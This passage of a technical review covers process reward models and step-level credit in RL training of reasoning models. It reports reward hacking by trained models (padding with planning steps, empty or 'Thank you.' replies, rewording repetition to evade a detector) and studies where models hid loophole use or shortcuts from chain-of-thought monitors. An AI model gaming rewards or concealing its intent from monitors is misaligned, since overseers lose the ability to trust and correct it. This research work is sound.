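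The experiment is still relevant to partial credit because developers have most use for step scores when a model can't yet solve a problem or nobody can check the answer. The scores were misleading in those conditions, and a developer who watched only the Skywork score would have seen steady improvement.

### Adding up steps or taking the weakest

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) blame the way training methods combine step scores. Reinforcement learning normally credits an action with the sum of all the rewards that follow it. If most steps get positive scores, a model can raise a response's total by adding steps that are easy to get right. Their method, PURE, scores a response by its lowest-scoring step instead.

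Suppose a PRM scores steps in the pens problem from −1 to 1, and the model can also write planning steps such as "First, find the price before the discount":

| Response | Step scores | Sum | Average | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.80 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.8, 0.8, −0.6 | 1.0 | 0.33 | −0.6 |
| B after three planning steps | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, −0.6 | 3.7 | 0.62 | −0.6 |
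| Three planning steps and no solution | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.90 | 0.9 |

When the scores are summed, padding lifts B above A even though B still gets the discount wrong. Averaging reduces the benefit of padding, and using the lowest step score removes it, because padding can't raise B's lowest score. However, the response with no solution beats A on all three measures, so using the lowest score wouldn't prevent the collapse that Tiwari and colleagues saw. Their Qwen run already used it as the reward.

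PURE also changes how credit reaches individual steps. If *w* is the weakest of *n* steps, the credit for step *t* is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

In practice, Cheng and colleagues approximate this by reweighting each step's score:

$$r_i^* = \frac{\exp(-r_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(-r_j/T)}\, r_i$$

With *T* set to 0.1, lowering a step's score by 0.1 multiplies its weight by about 2.7. Nearly all the weight falls on the lowest-scoring step, and existing software can sum the weighted scores as usual.

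Before any baseline is subtracted, summation gives the first planning step in the padded B a credit of 3.7, because the credit includes the scores of all later steps. Only the false discount gets negative credit. PURE gives all six steps −0.6, which avoids rewarding the padding but gives no partial credit to B's good prefix. Cheng and colleagues point out that an outcome reward treats a failed response in the same way.

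They found the same pattern in a real response about rotating a complex number, which had three planning steps and then six solution steps. Summation gave the planning steps advantages of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82. All six solution steps got negative advantages. Two of these had PRM scores of 0.90 and 0.70, but their advantages were negative because errors came later. This kind of update teaches the model to plan and then stop. With a gentler version of PURE's weighting, all nine advantages were negative, and the first incorrect step got the largest penalty.

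Other researchers had noticed the problem with padding. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) found that models trained on PRM scores repeated unnecessary steps. One of its remedies, Delta, rewards the change in score from one step to the next, so the total can't keep growing with the number of steps. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes models repeating early steps to "farm" partial credit, and penalises responses that loop without reaching the right answer by 0.3.

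### How long weakest-step scoring works

Cheng and colleagues trained three Qwen models on about 8,000 MATH problems, using a PRM they had trained on PRM800K's human labels. With summed scores, the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed at training step 25. By step 80, its average on five benchmarks was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training.

Weakest-step scoring worked much better:

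| Starting model | Before training | Step scores only | Outcome reward only | Step scores, plus outcome rewards on a tenth of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

Training on step scores alone matched outcome rewards without using any reference answers. It also took about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH. This is strong evidence that PRMs recognise more than style. The problems were easy enough for the models, unlike AIME for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, so training could favour correct reasoning that the models already produced.

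These scores come from the best saved version of each model, so they don't show what happened later in training. On the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, the PRM's scores rose and accuracy dropped sharply after about 270 training steps. Cheng and colleagues saw reward hacking in every run that relied on the PRM alone, and call it inevitable with PRMs of this type. Weakest-step scoring delays the failure, and the delay can leave time for useful training.

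They describe three kinds of hacking:

- **Planning without solving.** Asked to evaluate a trigonometric expression, a model wrote seven steps about which identities to use and ended by advising the reader to add the results. It never calculated anything.
- **One enormous step.** The software treated a double line break as the end of a step. With one choice of baseline, responses with more steps got larger penalties, so the model stopped writing double line breaks.
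- **No reasoning at all.** The model wrote "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or left the response empty. The PRM reads a response from beginning to end and scores each step without knowing what follows, so it can't tell that a harmless first sentence will also be the last.

They avoided the first kind by not summing the scores and the second by changing the baseline. The third was the most common when the PRM supplied the only reward, and adding outcome rewards on 800 of the 8,000 problems was enough to stabilize training. That combination also gave the best results on all three models. On the largest mathematics model it beat outcome rewards by 5 points, but 4.5 of those points come from AMC 2023, which has only 40 problems, so the gain is less convincing than it looks. The gains on the other models were 3.8 and 2.7 points.

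Training can also collapse when outcome rewards are included. Another combined run, with the weight of the step scores doubled, collapsed at step 365. A few steps earlier, the model had begun to produce long, repetitive responses with correct answers. Both the answer checker and the PRM accepted these, so repetition became more likely. Withholding the outcome reward from repetitive responses didn't help much, because the model learned to evade the repetition detector by rewording what it repeated.

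### Mixing scores with outcome rewards

In contrast to PURE's results, two other studies found that combining step scores with outcome rewards worked less well than using outcome rewards alone. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) added each response's average step score to its outcome reward, and *Save the Good Prefix* used a similar mixture as a baseline. Both studies used the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM and also tried a way of using it without maximising its scores. For *Beyond Correctness*, the last column gives the better of two versions.

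| Study | Starting model | Outcome reward only | Average step score mixed in | PRM used more selectively |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2 | 35.3 | 40.2 |
| Ye and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9 | 47.3 | 51.7 |
| Ye and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6 | 15.7 | 25.4 |
| *Save the Good Prefix* | Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| *Save the Good Prefix* | Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6 | 35.2 | 38.0 |
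| *Save the Good Prefix* | Qwen3-4B, non-thinking | 42.9 | 39.8 | 44.8 |

Mixing in the average step score lowered accuracy on all six models. In Ye and colleagues' runs, responses grew steadily longer and less varied as the model added repetitive steps that raised its average, much as padding raised B's average from 0.33 to 0.62. The PRM's quality may not have been the main problem, because mixing gave the 7-billion-parameter model almost the same score, 47.5%, when they replaced the Qwen PRM with a weaker 1.5-billion-parameter one.

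PURE differs from these methods in several ways besides its use of the weakest step, so the results don't isolate why its mixture worked, but they fit the explanation that averages and sums leave room for padding. The evidence on mixtures is also more varied than these studies suggest. The survey by Liu and colleagues cites work in which combining the two kinds of reward improved mathematical accuracy, but warns that models can exploit step scores by writing correct but irrelevant steps.

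### Using the PRM without maximising its scores

In *Save the Good Prefix*, the VPPO method uses the PRM only to locate the first error. Once a step passes the threshold, making it look more convincing adds no reward, so a step that scores 0.81 counts the same as one that scores 0.99. A failed response can receive at most half the reward of a correct one. The mixture baseline used the same PRM on the same problems and scored 2.8 to 5.0 points lower than VPPO.

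This limits reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it. A model can still gain by changing how it divides its reasoning, as it did with step inflation. An invalid step that the PRM scores above the threshold also extends the rewarded prefix. An empty opening sentence would usually get no reward, though, because VPPO doesn't reward the end of the prefix.

Ye and colleagues use the PRM to choose which responses to train on. Their method, PROF, has the model write more responses than it will train on, such as 16 to get eight. Among the correct responses, PROF keeps those with the highest average step scores. It also aims for equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses. One version selects incorrect responses at random, and the other tries to remove those whose steps look sound. The update uses only outcome rewards.

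In the pens problem, this filter would probably discard C if the PRM gave its division a low score. It might also discard B, in which case B's good prefix would be neither penalised nor credited. PROF therefore does more to guard against lucky successes than to give partial credit, and Ye and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from filtering the correct responses. On the Llama model, the version that also filtered wrong responses by score did slightly worse than GRPO.

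Discarding the lower-scoring half of correct responses removed 65.9% of those that Claude judged to have flawed reasoning, only modestly more than the 50% or so that discarding half at random would have removed. After training, Claude found flaws in 6% of correct responses from the model trained with PROF and 8% from the one trained with GRPO. A modest preference for sound reasoning may be enough when a method applies it throughout training and the model can't raise its reward by writing more steps.

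*VeriGate* (Agrawal et al.) describes the central problem as adding process rewards to GRPO without losing the reliability of answer checks. On this evidence, it is safer to use the PRM to direct where outcome-based credit goes than to use it as a source of open-ended scores.

### Step rewards from reference solutions

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) found in *Reward Granularity in RLVR* that step rewards alone beat both outcome rewards and mixtures of the two. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K's word problems. The step reward was the share of steps whose calculations matched those in a reference solution, with a penalty for responses more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. They tested accuracy on all 1,319 test questions and studied the reasoning of four versions of the model on 45 questions chosen to cover easy, medium and hard problems.

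| Reward | Accuracy | Valid reasoning, 45 questions | Steps that matched, 45 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% | 56% | 79% |
| Process only | 63.7% | 22% | 64% |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% | 84% |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.4% | – | – |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3% | – | – |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% | 77% |

The 10-point advantage over outcome rewards suggests that credit for correct steps can help a small model learn. But this reward came from matching a reference solution, not from a learned scorer that the model could exploit, so a vacuous sentence would receive no reward. Reference solutions also end with the answer, so a reward for matching their calculations probably includes some credit for getting the answer right.

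In the paper's own results on the 45 questions, only about 10 of the process-only model's responses had valid reasoning, compared with 18 for outcome rewards. This contradicts the abstract, which says that process-only training produced more valid steps. The process-only model's responses also differed most from the reference length, and a GPT-4o judge often found contradictions in them. The mixture with 90% process reward did best on validity while losing less than 3 points of accuracy.

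These figures are weak evidence. The process-only model also had the lowest share of matching steps, even though its reward measured that share, so the 45 questions may not represent its behaviour well. Each result comes from a single training run, so random variation could explain why the mixture with 10% process reward did worse than outcome rewards alone. Palandye and colleagues call the accuracy differences indicative and not statistically confirmed.

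In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026), models trained with outcome rewards alone became worse at abductive reasoning (inferring likely causes from observations) than they were before reinforcement learning. Adding a step reward for matching a known chain of reasoning, with a weight of 20%, reversed this decline under both training mixtures tested.

Outcome rewards can also stop being informative on easy tasks. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained 4-billion-parameter models to explain decisions that followed explicit rules, so a program could score the reasons exactly. Outcome-only rewards reached their ceiling within a few training steps, leaving the models little to learn from. But exact rewards for the reasons didn't produce a significant gain on other tasks, so a reward that resists hacking isn't necessarily useful.

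### Training the PRM against an adversary

If a model finds errors that a PRM accepts, one response is to look for such errors first and train the PRM to reject them. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains two 8-billion-parameter models, a generator and a PRM, against each other. The generator takes a correct step and tries to turn it into a wrong one that the PRM will accept. It receives a reward of 1 if the PRM accepts the wrong step, 0 if the PRM catches the error, and −1 if the step is still correct. The PRM receives 1 for each correct judgement and −1 for each mistake.

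In B, the generator could replace 8 × 0.75 = 6 with 8 − 0.25 = 7.75. Once the PRM learned to reject that, the generator needed a subtler error to earn a reward. In one probability problem, the generator at first miscounted the odd faces of a die, and later took a plain average where a weighted one was needed. Half of the PRM's training steps are correct. The other half come from current and earlier versions of the generator, so the PRM doesn't forget old errors.

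Juneja and colleagues then used the PRM as the reward for training a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model with GRPO. Accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 76.8% to 86.8%, compared with 80.0% with outcome rewards and 83.0% with the strongest other PRM they tried. On JEEBench, a set of difficult Indian entrance-exam problems, it rose from 43.2% to 58.6%, compared with 48.2% with outcome rewards.

Those are large gains, but the adversary covers only part of the problem. It corrupts individual steps from reference solutions to find invalid steps that the PRM accepts. It does not target the PRM's tendency to reward padding, planning without solving or an empty response, because none of these requires an invalid step. An automatic procedure also judges whether the generator's step is wrong by comparing its words, numbers and operations with the reference, so it could penalize a valid alternative.

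The PRM also continued to accept solutions that applied a theorem without checking its conditions, such as one that used a test for alternating series on a series whose terms didn't alternate. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the generator was too weak to produce such errors. This gap matters because neglected preconditions were the most common flaw among the lucky successes that Mang and colleagues studied.

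### What developers say about PRMs

DeepSeek tried PRMs early in the development of DeepSeek-R1 and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history from its technical reports, lists the reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step or to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. DeepSeek also wrote that a model-based process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and that retraining the PRM would complicate the work. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero without a learned reward model, using simple rules to check its answers and format.

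DeepSeek's concern extended beyond PRMs. *DeepSeek-R1* reports reward hacking with a trained model that scored helpfulness, and warns that optimising for such scores can reduce performance on complex reasoning. PURE's results support DeepSeek's claim that PRMs "inevitably" lead to reward hacking, but only when all the reward comes from a PRM. They don't justify rejecting PRMs altogether, because adding a small amount of outcome reward kept PURE's training stable, and VPPO improved accuracy without maximising PRM scores.

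*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a narrower role for trained judges in coding tasks. A program first tests each submission in a separate environment. If the submission passes, a judge checks whether the code exploited the tests. If the judge finds a successful hack, the submission earns zero. The judge can therefore deny credit for a false success, but it can't give credit to a submission that failed the tests. A model can still gain by hiding a hack from the judge, but only if its code passes the tests.

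Beam's developers also use judges to investigate tasks on which every attempt failed. Sometimes the task is simply hard, but the requirements may also be unclear, the environment broken or the grading wrong. If the grading is wrong, a response marked as failed may contain no error for a PRM to find.

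## Did the credited step affect the answer?

Even a perfect judge of validity can credit a step that made no difference to the answer. Suppose a model recognises the pens problem from its earlier training and has effectively settled on 6 pounds before it starts writing. It might still write response A's three valid steps. Rewarding 4 × 2 = 8 makes the model more likely to write that line, even though the 6 came from memory. On an unfamiliar problem, the model could write equally tidy working and give a wrong answer.

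Reading the response can't reveal this, so researchers change the prompt or the working and check whether the answer changes too.

### Hints, cuts and inserted mistakes

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues biased prompts towards particular answers. In one test, they reordered the options in the example questions so that the right answer was always (A). Models often switched to the favoured answer on a new question. Their explanations argued for that answer on other grounds and almost never mentioned the pattern, even though it had affected the answer.

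In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, published the same year, Lanham and colleagues changed the model's reasoning instead of the prompt. They cut it short and asked for an answer, inserted mistakes, reworded it, or replaced it with filler. The answers depended heavily on the written reasoning for some tasks but hardly changed for others.

Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, repeated the hint test on models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Training with outcome rewards raised this rate at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

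Researchers trained models on tasks with a deliberate loophole in the reward. The models learned to use the loophole on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. The models date from early 2025, so these rates may not apply to current ones. But the experiment shows that outcome rewards can reinforce an argument that had little to do with the answer.

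### Measuring dependence and completeness

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) ask how outcome training changes the role of written reasoning. They use two measures. Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) builds on the truncation test. Take a response with *T* tokens of reasoning, and let *p*ₖ be the probability that the model gives its final answer if it must answer after the first *k* tokens. Then

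$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are. It is 0 if they are equal and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 if they are as different as possible.

Suppose two models write response A word for word. Each step counts as one token, to keep the sum short. The table shows the probability of answering 6 pounds if the response stops after a given step.

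| Model | After 12 / 3 = 4 | After 4 × 2 = 8 | After 8 × 0.75 = 6 | CIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works out the answer as it writes | 30% | 50% | 98% | 0.23 |
| Settled on the answer early | 95% | 97% | 98% | 0.002 |

A PRM would give both responses the same scores because it sees only the text.

Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) measures whether the reasoning contains enough detail to determine the answer. The researchers delete the final answer from the reasoning and have another model, GPT-4o-mini, follow what remains, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. Response A passes because 8 × 0.75 leads to 6 with or without the question. A response consisting only of "find the price of the pens, then take off the discount" would fail because the numbers are only in the question.

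Neither measure tests whether a step is valid. C's division could score well on both, because the answer depends on it and 12 / 2 gives 6 even without the question. B's false discount could score well too.

### What outcome training did on 40 tasks

Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises that programs can grade. The tasks included geometry, ciphers, sorting words and rotating matrices. The model trained on 20,000 examples of each task, with up to 1,024 tokens for reasoning.

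CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1, so cutting the reasoning short had little effect on the answer. Outcome training also tended to preserve whatever role the reasoning already had, since tasks with higher starting scores tended to have higher final scores (rank correlation of 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR).

Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks with smaller gains, SR fell 63% of the time. Across all tasks, gains in accuracy correlated with gains in SR (0.57), but the correlation with CIR was only 0.17, too weak to distinguish from chance.

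One explanation is that the model could do many of these tasks without reasoning in writing. To test this, the researchers trained separate models to answer immediately. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the models trained to reason were on average about 5 points less accurate than those trained to answer immediately. On tasks where either measure ended high, reasoning raised accuracy by 18 points.

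This comparison is the strongest evidence in the paper, because it doesn't depend on how the model reacts to a truncated response. It also shows that on the low-scoring tasks, a PRM could reward sound steps and teach the model to write more of them without affecting its answers. By the end of training, one Llama model wrote no steps at all on futoshiki, a number puzzle. Its reasoning consisted of the words "reasoning process here", which it had copied from the instructions.

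The results are less discouraging for harder problems. On the most difficult level of MATH, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Accuracy rose by 45 points, so the 50-point threshold is a pattern in one set of tasks, not a general rule. Most of the ReasoningGym tasks were also outside mathematics, and the models had 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. More tasks ended with a high SR on the largest model.

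Even when the answer depends more on the reasoning, the reasoning can still be wrong, as the paper's own example from MATH shows. The problem asks for the area of the region where *y* ≥ |*x*| and *y* ≤ −|*x*| + 3. This region is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5) and an area of 4.5. After training, the model described it as a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), which also has an area of 4.5. Yu and colleagues present the response as an example of longer and clearer reasoning, and it is, but it reached the correct answer by luck.

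### Two ways to make the reasoning matter

The researchers then tried to raise both measures on eight of the tasks where they were close to zero. Before reinforcement learning, they had the model imitate a few solutions written by OpenAI's o3-mini. They trained it only on the reasoning, not the final answers, so that it would learn a method instead of the results.

| Solutions imitated first | CIR after training | SR after training |
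|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Without examples, accuracy levelled off at about 30%. With more examples, it reached roughly 50% to 63%. Outcome rewards can strengthen useful reasoning only if the model already writes some, and a few dozen examples seem to be enough to get it started. But o3-mini's solutions also taught the model how to do the tasks, so the gain in accuracy doesn't come only from greater dependence on the text.

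The other remedy needs no examples. It adds one of the measures to the outcome reward:

$$r = r_{\text{outcome}} + \beta\,\text{CIR} \qquad \text{or} \qquad r = r_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha\,\text{SR}$$

To save computation, the researchers calculated CIR at only ten points in each response. With weights of 1, each reward raised the measure it targeted and generally the other one too, while accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary training. A model could raise SR by copying the question into its reasoning, so the researchers deleted paraphrases of the question and measured SR again. SR still improved, which removed most of the concern.

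These rewards also give a failed response partial credit. If B's answer depended on its working, B would earn more than a failed response whose answer didn't, even in a group where every answer was wrong. But as with SGPO, the credit goes to the whole response, including B's false discount. On tasks that the starting model almost never solved, the extra reward didn't reliably improve accuracy. This makes sense, because learning to rely on written steps helps only if some of them are right.

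A model can also increase its CIR reward by delaying its decisive calculation until late in the response, or by becoming worse at answering without working through the problem. Accuracy held up in these experiments, which suggests that neither became a serious problem.

### What a truncated response can't show

A low CIR doesn't prove that a model settled on its answer before writing anything. If the model works out the answer halfway through and spends the rest checking it, most of the later terms in the sum are close to zero. Suppose the model in the table that works out its answer wrote three more steps confirming that 6 pounds was right. Its CIR would fall from 0.23 to about 0.11, even though it used the first three steps exactly as before. This is a practical concern because reasoning models often spend many steps confirming their first candidate answer.

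Like GRPO-VPS, truncation can fail to show that an early step matters. A model forced to answer right after 12 / 3 = 4 still has two calculations to make, so the step may appear useless even though the rest of the solution uses its result.

An answer may depend on a step's text without depending on its meaning. If cutting 4 × 2 = 8 changes the answer, the model might have needed the number 8, or it might have used the extra tokens for calculations it never wrote down. Changing the 8 and letting the model continue distinguishes these possibilities better than truncation does.

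### The effect of a single sentence

To measure what one sentence contributes, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, let the model finish its reasoning instead of forcing an answer. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 that started just before it, leaving the model free to write something else. They compared the final answers using

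$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(\text{answer} \mid S \text{ replaced}) \,\|\, p(\text{answer} \mid S \text{ kept})\,\big]$$

where *D*<sub>KL</sub>, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. They discarded replacements that meant nearly the same as the original. Otherwise, a sentence that the model usually rewrites in other words would look unimportant.

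The main experiments tested a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on ten MATH problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, the researchers studied one correct and one incorrect response. The responses averaged 144 sentences.

Calculations had the largest effect when the researchers forced the model to answer immediately. But when they let it continue, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work mattered more than calculations or recalled facts. Once the model has decided to find the price of four lots of pens, it will nearly always write 4 × 2 = 8, so the calculation itself changes little.

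One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20 bits. That is wrong, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. The model's chance of reaching the correct answer fell steadily as it pursued this idea. In sentence 13, it decided to convert the number to decimal instead, and the chance rose sharply. The conversion gave 419,430, which has 19 binary digits. The model noticed the conflict with its earlier answer, checked its arithmetic and explained the mistake. Forcing the model to answer right after sentence 13 didn't reveal the sentence's importance, because the model hadn't done the conversion yet.

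If the same response had gone wrong again after sentence 13 and ended with a wrong answer, the training method VPPO would have penalized the change of plan because it came after the first error. VinePPO, another training method, measures a step's value by letting the model continue from that step, so it would have rewarded the change.

Importance has no sign, so it can't determine credit on its own. B's false discount would count as very important because it changes the usual answer from 6 to 7.75. The change in a critic's value estimate has a sign, but it still rewards C's lucky division. A developer could combine both measures with a validity check and credit steps that are sound, helpful and not already inevitable.

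Planning sentences matter because useful calculations follow them, but models trained on summed PRM scores learned to write plans and then stop. A method that credits a plan by how often its continuations reach the correct answer avoids this, because a plan without useful calculations after it doesn't raise the chance of a correct answer.

The study covered only 20 responses in its main experiments, and its researchers call the work preliminary. Two other methods gave partial support. One examined the model's attention, which determines how much each token draws on earlier text, and found that later sentences drew most on sentences used for planning, doubting or checking. The other blocked attention to one sentence and measured how the rest of the response changed. Its results correlated positively with the resampling results for 19 of the 20 responses, but the average correlation was only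 0.20.

None of these tests fully measures a sentence's importance when the model has another way to reach the same answer. If a model can reach 6 pounds by two routes, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so both appear unimportant. The researchers acknowledge this problem. It also affects credit based on changes in value, where a valid step earns little if the model would probably have found another way.

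*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) reaches a starker conclusion using its own measure of each step's causal effect. In the models it tested on common reasoning benchmarks, only a small subset of steps had much influence on the answer. Many others were "decorative", and the two kinds often alternated within a response. The researchers also found a direction in the model's internal activity that affects whether it uses a step, which suggests that the distinction isn't just a product of the test. They describe the method as approximate and note that it can miss some causal routes, so a low score is weak evidence that a particular step didn't affect the answer.

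If most steps are decorative, a PRM that scores every step gives much of its reward to text that doesn't affect the answer. Withholding credit from low-scoring steps would be the simplest remedy, but it could leave useful checks unrewarded. A check that finds no error leaves the answer unchanged, so it looks decorative, but the habit of checking is valuable because it sometimes catches an error. A developer would have to average over many responses to see the benefit of checking.

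### Irrelevant reasoning can still improve answers

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on tasks where a formal solver could check every step. The models learned to write the solver's working followed by its solution, and they did much better than models trained on solutions alone. But even after training only on correct working, they sometimes wrote invalid steps and still reached the right solution.

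The researchers then paired each training problem with unrelated working. In the pens example, this would mean steps about the speed of a train, followed by the correct answer of 6 pounds. Models trained on this data performed about as well as those trained on the correct working, and did better on problems unlike the ones in training.

When a model's accuracy improves after training on credited steps, the steps may have taught it to reason, but the improvement could also come from having more tokens to compute with or from learning a format that suits the task. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need a control that gives the same amount of credit to irrelevant or randomly chosen steps. Few step-reward methods have been tested this way.

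Validity can still matter despite this finding. These models learned by imitation, on narrow tasks, and started with no knowledge of language. A pretrained language model has already learned to treat written steps as information, so bad steps may affect it more. When Setlur, Garg and colleagues inserted harmful steps into otherwise successful solutions, the model trained to imitate those solutions got worse. Harmful steps may do more damage than irrelevant ones because they point the model towards a particular wrong continuation.

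Accuracy alone can't show whether step credit strengthened valid reasoning. Someone also has to check whether the steps are valid and whether the answers depend on them.

### The cost of penalizing what a model writes

A model's written reasoning may not match how it reached its answer, and training on that reasoning can weaken the match. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally affected the model's written reasoning as well as its solutions. They cite this as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

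The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) on the forum LessWrong. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model.

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with shortcuts | Rose by 26% |
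| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. If shortcuts rose by 26%, as the features associated with them did, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would have grown from 11 to about 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. These figures are rough because a solution can have such features without containing a shortcut. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the fall.

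OpenAI reported a similar problem in its 2025 paper *CoT Monitoring*. Its researchers used one model to read a second model's reasoning and catch it exploiting flaws in coding tasks. When they also penalized reasoning that revealed the exploits, the second model learned to keep using them without revealing its intent. The researchers suggested avoiding strong optimization pressure on written reasoning.

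The pressure can be unintentional. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that models trained with a drift penalty like GRPO's learned to exploit the reward while writing as if they were solving the problem properly. A plausible explanation is that the reference copy rarely writes about cheating, so the penalty discourages such text, while the reward for cheating is large enough to outweigh the penalty on the act itself.

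Training with a PRM or another step judge also puts pressure on what the model writes. Suppose a model tends to reach 6 pounds in the pens problem by dividing 12 by 2, and the judge penalizes the division. The model could switch to valid reasoning, as the developer hopes, or it could keep the habit that leads it to 6 and write response A's steps above the answer. In the second case, the outcome reward would stay the same, but the step scores would improve, and so would the results of any test that relies on a judge reading the solution, including CoT-Pass@K. Changing the discount to 50% would expose the problem if the model still answered 6.

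CAPO is closest to Google's situation because it lowers the reward for wrong steps even in responses with correct answers. A model could avoid that penalty by leaving the wrong step out. VPPO gives a model less incentive to do this, since it doesn't check the steps of successful responses.

The comparison has limits. In a coding task, the shortcut is in the finished code, so a model can do just as well without mentioning it. In a long mathematical solution, the model often needs the written steps to reach its answer. If it can't work out the price of the pens in its head, it can't omit 4 × 2 = 8, and if it replaces a bad step with a valid one that it then uses, its reasoning has improved. The results on the 40 tasks suggest that the risk is greatest where a model can answer just as well without writing anything, because a step reward can then change the text without changing how the model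 gets its answer.

Step rewards can encourage good text as well as discourage bad text. A model can avoid a penalty for mentioning shortcuts by writing less, but it has to write a valid step to get credit for one. Rewarding valid steps therefore gives the model some reason not to leave out its reasoning, though it doesn't prevent the model from writing valid steps that it doesn't use to reach its answer.

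Developers could reduce the risk by scoring only the solution that a model presents to the reader, not the longer private reasoning before it. That reasoning would then remain a better guide to how the model works. But much of the useful exploration in a failed response, including changes of plan like sentence 13, happens there and would get no direct step credit. VinePPO partly avoids this tradeoff because it credits a step by sampling what follows, without judging the wording. Even this method could teach a model to leave out an admission if writing it made a correct answer less likely.

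## When can a step be checked instead of judged?

A model trained against a step judge can increase its reward by changing its wording, even if its reasoning doesn't improve. Wording matters less when the reward comes from a proof checker, a match with a known sub-answer, or a test. But each of these checks covers only part of what makes a step good, so a model can still be rewarded for steps that are flawed in ways the check doesn't cover.

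### Proof steps that a program can check

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs that a computer can check. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind used Lean to train AlphaProof, a system that solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

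A Lean proof starts with a goal, which is the statement to prove. Each step is a command, called a tactic, that adds known facts or changes the remaining goals. Lean reports an error if it can't carry out the tactic under the rules of its logic. When no goals remain, Lean's kernel checks the finished proof. An unfinished proof can contain the placeholder "sorry", which marks a gap.

For the pens problem, let *p* be the price of one pen in pounds. The known fact is 3*p* = 2, and the goal is to prove that 12*p* × 0.75 = 6. A model could propose these steps:

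| Proposed step | Lean's response | Effect on the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 12*p* = 8 | Accepts it | Adds a useful fact |
| 12*p* × 0.75 = 7.75 | Rejects it | None |
| 12 / 2 = 6 | Accepts it | Adds a true fact that doesn't help |

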